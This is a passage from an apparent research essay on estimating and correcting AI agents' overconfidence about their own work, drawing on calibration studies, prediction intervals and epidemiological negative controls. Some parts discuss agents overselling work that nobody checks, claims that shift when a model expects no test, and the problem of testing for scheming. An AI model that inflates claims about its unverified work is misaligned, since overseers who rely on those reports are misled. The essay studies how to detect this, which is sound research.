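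On medical topics outside its training, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates of its chance of success had a correlation of 0.81 with its accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. The estimates were furthest off on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer, because it gave itself a high chance of success on many of them. It also never estimated less than 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options, although its true accuracy was often far lower.

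Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with the same model's estimates correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic test wasn't really a new topic. The model had trained on adding and subtracting one-digit numbers and on multiplying by larger numbers, and was then tested on multiplying by one-digit numbers.

The researchers tested every trained model on every set of questions to find out whether arithmetic itself was the reason. Models trained on arithmetic gave estimates that followed accuracy more closely than consistency on arithmetic questions, but followed consistency more closely on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine gave estimates that followed consistency more closely on all the questions, including arithmetic. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the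 more closely the estimates matched consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of learning. In the general kind, the model learns to detect how firmly it favors an answer, which it can do for any question. In the local kind, it learns how well it tends to do on familiar topics. The general kind appeared early in training and the local kind later. When the researchers read the estimates from the middle of the network instead of the end, the general kind remained but the local kind largely disappeared.

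This would also explain the early result from Kadavath and colleagues, whose model, after training on trivia, could still tell right arithmetic answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated on new tasks. A competent model tends to give correct answers consistently, so consistency often helps identify which answers are right. It is much less useful for estimating how many are right, because that depends on how often the model is consistently wrong.

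Suppose a trained model reports 95% confidence whenever it strongly favors one answer. On familiar topics, 95 of 100 such answers are correct, so the signed bias is zero. On an unfamiliar topic, the model has learned a common misconception, and only 60 of 100 are correct. The bias is now 35 points, but the model has no internal sign of the change, because a firmly held false belief looks the same as a true one. Asking it again wouldn't reveal the error either. If the engineer's agent misreads what the login service is supposed to do, it may do so in all 20 attempts, and the agreement between the patches would look like strong evidence that they work.

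The study tested models far smaller than today's best on factual questions, which they answered without reasoning first. A model that can reason or run code has other ways to find its mistakes. The study is still the clearest evidence that training on checkable questions can produce excellent calibration on similar questions but a different, less useful signal on less similar ones.

### Whether capable agents would correct themselves

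A model that forecasts well may still be poorly calibrated about its own work. This could matter a great deal if companies rely on advanced AI systems to help build more powerful ones. A system that overestimated how well it understood a safety problem might sincerely recommend going ahead. Methods that look inside a model for signs of deception might not help, because the system wouldn't be deceiving anyone.

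A common objection is that any AI system capable enough to cause a catastrophe would already have corrected its general overconfidence. Building a dangerous technology takes many decisions and corrections, and general overconfidence is easy to notice after a few failures. Lowering every estimate would then fix it and takes almost no effort. On this view, research on the problem would do little to make the world safer.

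The reply is that an agent can correct itself only where it finds out the truth. For example, hospitals have plenty of old cases that show whether a patient with chest pain had a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. An agent could test itself on those cases, measure its bias and adjust. It would struggle where the truth is hard to obtain, or where it needs many more examples than a person would to see which cases it gets wrong. It would also remain miscalibrated on questions it never had a reason to check, and one of those could suddenly become important.

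The two sides partly disagree about what needs explaining. The objection is about overconfidence that appears in all subjects, even those with plenty of feedback. The reply is about errors in particular subjects where feedback is scarce, which are the relevant kind for self-assessments that can't be verified.

Evidence from current models also suggests that lowering every estimate by the same amount wouldn't be enough. GPT-4o's average bias over Michael and colleagues' six sets was +11 points. If it had lowered every estimate by 11 points, its bias would have gone from −5 to −16 on science and from −14 to −25 on reading. A model has to learn where it is overconfident as well as by how much, and that requires known answers in each area.

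Models don't always learn from failure when they have the chance. Barkan and colleagues' coding models either barely responded to their own results or adjusted only part of the way. Cash and colleagues' chatbots got less feedback, because nobody told them which answers were right after a short practice round. But people in the same position improved their estimates on the sketch task, while the chatbots' estimates got worse. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, suggests in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that a model might do better with "thousands or millions of trials". Developers can supply that many trials for tasks with automatic tests, but not for one-off judgements about whether a new system is safe.

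### From neutral forecasts to self-assessments

The easiest version of the method would measure a model's bias on neutral forecasts, such as rainfall or election turnout, and use it to correct the model's claims about its own work. No published study appears to have directly tested whether the first bias predicts the second by measuring both in the same models.

Michael and colleagues' data contain the nearest substitute. The lifespan questions require a neutral estimate about other people, while in the last set each model judges an answer it believes is its own. The rank correlation between the models' biases on the two sets is 0.34, but with only 11 models, the true figure could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

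Subtracting each model's lifespan bias from its confidence in the given answers helps seven of the 11 models, and the average size of the bias falls from 17 points to 11. But subtracting the group's average lifespan bias, 7 points, from every model's confidence works just as well. The improvement comes from the models being mostly overconfident on both sets, and knowing a particular model's lifespan bias adds nothing. The correction can also make a model's bias worse. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident about lifespans, so the correction would have raised its confidence in the given answers, which was already 44 points too high.

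These answers also weren't really the models' own, and judging a short answer about a passage is much simpler than judging a patch. A proper test would have coding agents forecast outside events and then estimate whether patches will pass hidden tests. Both sets of questions would be balanced for difficulty and worded the same way. If the true correlation were 0.3, researchers would need about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. They could reach that number more easily by including several versions of each model, although related versions would count for less than independent ones.

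## Correcting a claim that cannot be checked

Even without proof that bias carries over, a company that has to act on its agent's claims must use some number. A corrected figure should therefore come with a range that reflects how much the bias could change from one subject to another. The calculation has four steps:

1. Restate the claim as a proposition with a probability.
2. Measure the agent's signed bias in several checkable domains.
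3. Measure how much the bias varies between those domains.
4. Subtract the average bias from the claim, and use the variation to put a range around the result.

### Restating the claim

Suppose the agent reports that its latest change to the login service is "95% safe". The agent could mean that there is a 95% chance the change never lets an intruder in, or that 95 of every 100 logins will be secure. These are very different claims, because if each login has a 95% chance of being secure, the chance that 100 in a row are all secure is less than 1%.

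The engineer could instead ask for the probability that, within 90 days of release, somebody gets into another person's account because of this change. An investigator with enough time could find out whether that happened, so the question has a right answer even if nobody ever looks. She asks in a new conversation to avoid some of the bias that comes from authorship. To remove affirmation bias, she also asks separately for the probability that no such break-in happens, then averages that with 100% minus the first answer. Suppose this gives a 95% chance that the change is safe. The questions used to measure the agent's bias should have the same form.

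### From four biases to a corrected figure

Suppose the agent's signed bias is +10 points on forecasts of news events, +18 on old patches with good tests, +25 on database updates and +15 on server configuration. The average is 17 points and the standard deviation is 6.3. If the four biases are a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the bias in a new domain is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K)

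where K is the number of domains, s is the standard deviation between them, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With four domains, t is 3.18, so the interval is 17 ± 22, or about −5 to +39 points. The claim of 95% becomes 78%, with a range from 56% to 100%, since no probability can be higher than that.

The confidence interval for the average bias is much narrower, from 7 to 27 points, but the engineer needs to know the bias in one new domain, which may be far from the average.

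With 12 domains with the same average and spread, the prediction interval would run from about 3 to 31 points. Even with unlimited domains, it would run from about 5 to 29, because the true bias differs between subjects. Adding questions to the existing domains helps only by removing sampling error. With 100 questions in each, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which could account for half of the observed variance. Allowing for this error would narrow the interval for the true bias to about 0 to 34 points.

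Medical researchers use similar intervals to predict the result of a new study from earlier ones. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, compared the available methods and warned against reading too much into the 95%. The best-known method uses K − 2 degrees of freedom instead of K − 1, which has no convincing theoretical basis. With four domains, using K − 2 would widen the engineer's interval to about −13 to +47. The 95% is only an average over many uses of a method. When there are few studies, most intervals cover nearly all the possible results but a minority cover far fewer, and a researcher can't tell which kind she has.

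The result here also depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. Without it, one can say only that a fifth bias is equally likely to fall into any of the five gaps below, between and above the first four. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) uses this argument for groups of data. Three of the gaps lie between the lowest and highest bias, so the range from 10 to 25 points has only a 3 in 5 chance of including the fifth. For the lowest and highest biases to form a 95% interval, the company would need 39 domains.

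If the engineer is deciding on a single change, she can use the 78% and ignore the range. The range matters when the company relies on many such claims, because an error in the correction affects all of them at once. If the correction is exactly right and the outcomes are independent, about 78 of 100 changes rated at 95% will be safe, give or take 8. If the correction is uncertain, the number could be anywhere from the fifties to 100.

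### Treating the target as one more domain

The prediction interval assumes that the claims nobody can check are one more domain of the same kind as the four the company measured. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) gives the example of predicting an outcome for a child in a new classroom from data on children in other classrooms. The prediction works if the new classroom could just as well have been one of the original ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability.

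The company's target domain clearly fails this condition, because the company chose its four measured domains for having checkable answers and the target has none. This is more like predicting the results of the one school that refuses to hold exams. If the agent has learned to oversell work that nobody checks, its bias in the target domain could be +50 points while all four measured biases stayed the same. An analyst can widen the interval to allow for this, but must use judgement to choose the extra width, since the four measured biases contain no information about it.

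### Claims close to 100%

Subtracting percentage points gives strange results for extreme claims. If the agent gives its change a 99.9% chance of being safe, subtracting 17 points leaves 82.9%, which raises the chance of a break-in from 1 in 1,000 to 171 in 1,000. The alternative is to shift the log-odds, as the intercept in the recalibration formula does. A shift of −1.5 multiplies the odds of a break-in by about 4.5. This lowers the 99.9% to 99.55% and puts the chance of a break-in between 4 and 5 in 1,000.

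At 95%, the two methods give similar figures, 78% and 81%. Results for claims of about 95% therefore can't show which method to use at 99.9%, where the two methods' implied failure rates differ by a factor of almost 40.

The better scale depends on why the agent is wrong. A shift in log-odds suits an agent that gives all favorable evidence somewhat too much weight, but not one that sometimes misunderstands the task without noticing. Suppose such misunderstandings happen in 2% of tasks and the resulting change is always unsafe. Then no corrected claim should exceed 98%, and a claim of 99.9% should become 97.9%. The implied failure rate of 2.1% is more than four times the rate implied by the log-odds shift.

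The prediction interval can also be calculated in log-odds. If the shifts needed in four domains averaged −1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the range would be 42% to 96% for a claim of 95%, and 97.4% to 99.92% for a claim of 99.9%. Ranges calculated this way never go above 100%, but the one for 99.9% looks reassuringly narrow only because of the choice of scale.

Testing an extreme claim directly takes a lot of data. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. A company therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, or about 4,700 if one trial fails. Ruling out a very pessimistic correction takes much less data. If the true chance of success were 82.9%, 20 successes in a row would happen only about 2% of the time.

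### Negative controls in epidemiology

Epidemiologists estimate the bias in a result they can't check by running the same analysis on cases where they know the answer. To find out whether a drug causes bleeding, they often compare the medical records of people who took it with those of people who didn't. The groups may differ in other ways, for instance because doctors prescribe the drug mainly to frail patients, so the comparison can show an effect that doesn't exist. Researchers can measure this bias by repeating the analysis with drugs known not to cause bleeding, called negative controls. Since the true effect of these drugs on bleeding is zero, any effect the analysis finds beyond chance is bias.

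In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) reproduced three published analyses. In one, the antidepressant sertraline appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding in the upper digestive tract by 2.2, with a p-value below 0.001. They then ran the same analysis on 46 drugs with no known link to such bleeding. They found statistically significant harm for 33 of them, when chance alone should produce two or three. On average, these drugs appeared to multiply the odds by about 2.5, so the result for sertraline was not unusual.

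Their correction closely resembles the calculation for the agent. They assumed that the bias in the logarithm of each effect was normally distributed, and estimated the mean and standard deviation of the bias from the negative controls. They then compared the estimated effect of the drug of interest with that distribution, widened to allow for the estimate's own sampling error. The p-value for sertraline rose to 0.71.

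In another analysis, of the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and liver injury, the mean bias was close to zero but the standard deviation was 0.54, so a harmless drug could easily have appeared to almost triple the odds of injury or to cut them by two-thirds. Isoniazid appeared to quadruple the odds, which was still significant after the correction (p = 0.01). Similarly, a company that finds an average bias of zero across several domains can't assume that its agent will be unbiased in the next one.

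Schuemie and colleagues tested the correction by leaving out one negative control at a time and using the rest to correct its result. The number of significant results fell from 83 of 126 to 10, close to the 6 expected by chance.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove this bias. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* points out that a larger database reduces random error but not systematic error. It extends the method from p-values to confidence intervals, which also requires positive controls, or cases with a known effect. In *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018) made these artificially. They started with 52 conditions that no depression treatment should cause, such as ingrown nails, and added simulated cases until the risk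 was 1.5, 2 or 4 times as high. They compare the procedure to calibrating a scale with objects of known weight. A company could similarly plant faults in working patches to find out whether its agent is more optimistic about bad work.

### Objections to negative controls

In *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016), Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen object that the correction depends on estimating the distribution of bias correctly, and that nobody knows how far real data depart from this assumption. They also found that the correction can make researchers miss many real effects, and called its routine use premature. In one of their simulations, the correction did harm because the negative controls were all badly biased while the drug of interest was almost unbiased.

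Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* that no sensible researcher would continue after seeing harmless drugs appear to triple the risk. Real negative controls vary much more than the simulated ones did, so their distribution probably includes the bias of the drug of interest. But Schuemie and colleagues acknowledged having "no evidence" that this assumption holds outside the set of negative controls. Leaving out one control at a time can't provide that evidence, because every control tested this way belongs to the set.

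*Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) used simulations to test how much the choice of controls matters. When a hidden factor distorted the results, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 31% of the time. Correcting the intervals with controls affected by the same factor raised this to between 79% and 91%, while using controls it did not affect raised it to only 36%. The latter controls showed little bias, so the correction barely widened the intervals. Using 30 controls instead of five generally made little difference.

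This is a serious problem for measuring a model's optimism with neutral forecasts, which may not trigger the bias that matters. The 2014 paper makes the same point with an example from nutrition research. Other foods are probably good negative controls for a study of one food, but the last digit of a person's zip code is not, because it will show no bias no matter what is wrong with the study. A coding agent's rainfall forecasts may likewise show no bias even if the agent is optimistic about its own work.

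*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of choosing controls. Researchers can pick a few that share the suspected causes of bias with the question of interest, or use so many different ones that they should represent the full range of biases. Nobody can verify that the controls share those causes or represent that range, and researchers often don't defend whichever assumption they make. In a review of 184 papers cited by Bots and colleagues, only 4.3% explained why the controls should share the bias. The first approach seems better for a company with time to build only four or five question sets. The company should choose questions about the agent's own work that are similar in difficulty to the claims it wants to correct.

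Reducing the bias at its source is better still. In their reply, Schuemie and colleagues compared two analyses of the same painkillers. In the crude analysis, the bias varied so much that no result between 0.6 and 2.1 times the risk could have been significant after correction, even with unlimited data. The other analysis matched similar patients, which removed most of the bias, so the correction changed little and it mattered less whether its assumptions were true. Before applying any correction, a company can likewise ask for estimates in a new conversation and tell the reviewing agent to look for bugs. Training the agent on the checkable questions is not a substitute, because it may remove only the bias that the company can measure.

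### Warnings that require no answers

Even without known answers, a company can compare the agent's behavior on checkable and uncheckable claims. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) develops two such checks for image classifiers. It uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. If the target is 90%, the set should include the right answer 90% of the time.

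Suppose researchers need to classify color photographs but have labels only for radar images. They also have unlabelled pairs of images, each showing the same place in a radar image and a photograph. Doula uses these pairs to train a program that translates radar images into photographs, then applies it to the labelled radar images. The translated images keep their labels, so the researchers can use them to decide how large the sets of answers should be.

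The translation may be imperfect, so the first check compares the classifier's uncertainty about translated and real photographs. If 40% of the translated images but only 32% of the real ones fall below some level of uncertainty, the real ones seem harder to classify, and the gap is 8 points. The method finds the largest such gap, adds an allowance for sampling error, and subtracts the total from the permitted error rate. If the gap and the allowance together came to 8 points, a permitted error rate of 10% would fall to 2%, which would make the sets larger.

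The second check applies when researchers instead give more weight to the translated images that most resemble real photographs. The check is to compute the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each image. If 10 of 100 images share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 10, a sign that the result depends on too few examples.

Doula tested 328 combinations of data, image distortions and translation programs. In 11 of them, the uncorrected sets fell short of the target by more than a percentage point. The first check fixed all 11, but it overcorrected. The sets then included the right answer 97.8% of the time on average and were 1.82 times as large. For radar and photographs, the measured mismatch was 32 points, far more than the permitted error of 10%. The corrected sets contained 2.5 labels on average instead of about one.

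A company could build similar pairs by showing its agent an old patch with its tests and then without them. Both versions have the same correct answer, so any difference in the agent's estimates comes from seeing the tests. The company could then compare the agent's estimates for old patches shown without their tests to its estimates for patches that never had any. If the two sets are very different, the correction probably won't carry over.

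Similar estimates would prove much less. An agent can be just as confident about untested patches as about tested ones while being wrong far more often, and Doula acknowledges that such shifts are hard to detect without answers. Doula also proves that no method can guarantee useful results without either answers or assumptions. For a yes-or-no claim with a 90% target, the sets would have to contain at least 1.8 of the two possible answers on average in the worst case, so the method would mostly have to reply "yes or no".

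In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a similar result for stated probabilities. Some pairs of situations look identical without the answers, and any correction will have a calibration error of at least 25 points in one of the two.

### Testing the correction

A company can start by leaving out one domain at a time and predicting its bias from the biases in the others. In the worked example, the prediction is 14 points for database updates, where the true bias is 25, and 19 points for news events, where it is 10. Subtracting the predictions reduces the average size of the bias across the four domains from 17 points to 6, so the correction works well.

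Real biases can vary much more. Michael and colleagues measured the biases of 11 models on six sets of questions. Predicting each model's bias on each set from its biases on the other five gives 66 tests of the same prediction interval. The interval contains the true bias in 62 of them, or 94%, which is almost exactly the intended rate. All four misses were on the logic puzzles, where some models were far more overconfident than on any other set. But the intervals are 98 points wide on average, so even with the right coverage they rarely exclude anything a company would want to exclude and are useless for correcting a claim.

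If experts can review some of the claims, they must choose them at random. Reviewers who pick suspicious-looking patches will overestimate the fault rate, and the agent will seem more optimistic than it is. With 50 reviewed patches, the estimate of the bias has a margin of error of about ±12 points.

Even a very small sample from the new domain can beat a correction from another domain. Afrin and Shihab had 13 language models judge answers in eight subjects, including mathematics, summarization and programming, and tested 1,176 transfers of a correction from one subject to another. Using the usual intercept and slope fitted on the first subject did harm in 34% of transfers. Adjusting only the slope, using 16 known answers from the new subject, did harm in 9%. The difference is large, though most of the judges were small models and each subject had only 40 questions.

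Their results also suggest that a correction won't reliably carry over just because the share of correct answers is about the same in both subjects. The difference in accuracy had a correlation of only 0.25 with how badly a transfer failed, and 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. A formal test designed to prove failure from this difference had only a 13% chance of detecting a failed transfer, even with 1,024 known answers.

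The company can combine the sample with data from its other domains. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) develops prediction sets that use both data from other groups and a few observations from the group of interest. A simpler method is to average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose the bias predicted from the four domains is 17 points (standard error 7) and the bias estimated from 50 expert reviews is 30 points (standard error 6.3). The combined estimate is about 24 points (standard error 4.7).

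For claims that nobody can check, even at great expense, the company can test the agent on checkable questions that become more like those claims in stages. It might begin with news events, then ask about other people's projects, patches by another model, the agent's own patches with visible tests, and finally its own patches with hidden tests. Before each stage, the company should use the earlier results to predict the agent's bias, and write the prediction down. If the predictions hold until the agent starts judging its own patches and then fail, authorship is the likely cause, and more news questions won't help.

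### Claude's estimates of task length

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025) reports Claude's estimates of how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would have taken a professional without AI. The estimates averaged about 90 minutes. Nobody had timed these tasks, so Anthropic tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their time.

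Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the title and description of each task. The rank correlation with the recorded times was 0.44 for its estimates and 0.50 for those of the developers, who knew the code. The developers' lead was larger on a logarithmic scale, where the correlations were 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Showing Claude ten other tasks with their true times raised its correlation on the logarithmic scale to 0.48 but lowered its rank correlation to 0.39.

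Claude generally overestimated the length of short tasks and underestimated the length of long ones. These errors partly cancel in an average, so a correction would need a slope as well as an intercept.

Anthropic also reworded its question and found that Claude's answers to the different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. The answers correlated far less with the recorded times, so the agreement between wordings mainly shows that Claude repeats its estimates consistently, including its errors.

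The check on software tasks is much better than no check, but most of the claims Anthropic wanted to make were about other kinds of work. The conversations covered law, management, teaching and menu planning, and Claude made its estimates from full transcripts instead of short descriptions. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no real-world data to validate those estimates. Testing the same method on timed work in two or three other professions would have shown whether the error stays the same outside software.

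A later check came closer to the target in one respect. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had a language model estimate task times from records of work with coding agents. The estimates were mostly within a factor of two or three of human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. With only 34 samples, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.91. METR also compared the model's estimates with people's estimates rather than recorded times, so any error that people and the model share would make the model look more accurate than it is.

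According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic later halved its estimate of the productivity gains after accounting for how often Claude fails. On API requests, Claude succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks under an hour and about 45% of the time on tasks over five hours. Even perfectly calibrated time estimates wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the original calculation left out failure. Correcting a probability or an estimate helps only if the claim being corrected includes everything that matters to the decision.

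### An experiment on the whole method

A proper test of the method would need two teams. The first would measure models' biases and correct the models' claims about the final stage. The second would keep the correct answers secret until the first team had published its corrections.

The researchers might use 20 models from several developers and the five stages described above, with 400 questions per stage. They would balance each stage for difficulty and ask the models for the probabilities of both success and failure. In a sixth and final stage, the models would write patches for 200 tasks that appeared to have no tests. Experts would have secretly written a thorough test for each task, and the second team would run the same tests on every model's patches. Giving every model the same tasks would keep the cost down and prevent a model from looking optimistic just because its tasks were harder.

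In the final stage, a randomly chosen half of the requests would mention that automated tests will follow, and the other half would contain no sign of a check. A difference in bias between the halves would show that a model's claims depend on whether it expects a check.

Before seeing any results from the final stage, the first team would publish a corrected probability for every patch and a 95% prediction interval for each model's bias. The second team would compare these corrections with four alternatives:

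- leaving the models' claims as they are
- subtracting the average bias of all 20 models in the first five stages
- ignoring the claims and giving every patch the model's pass rate on its earlier patches
- fitting a correction to 16 checked patches from the final stage and testing it on the rest.

The comparison with the average of all models would show whether a particular model's record adds anything, and the comparison with the pass rate would show whether the model's estimates are worth correcting at all.

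A reasonable threshold for success would be reducing the bias of at least 15 of the 20 models, which a correction no better than chance would do only about 2% of the time. At most three of the 20 prediction intervals should miss the true bias, since there is less than a 2% chance that accurate 95% intervals would miss four or more. The researchers would also need to set a maximum width in advance, perhaps 40 points, because intervals as wide as those from Michael and colleagues' data could otherwise pass. Both probabilities assume that the models are independent of one another.

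If the correction fails only in the final stage, that would suggest that models become more biased when a claim appears uncheckable, and no set of openly checkable questions would then be enough. Success would justify using the correction for ordinary patches that a company can't afford to review. It would be weaker evidence about a claim such as "the next model is not scheming", because the experts in this experiment can write a test for every patch, but nobody knows how to write a test for scheming.
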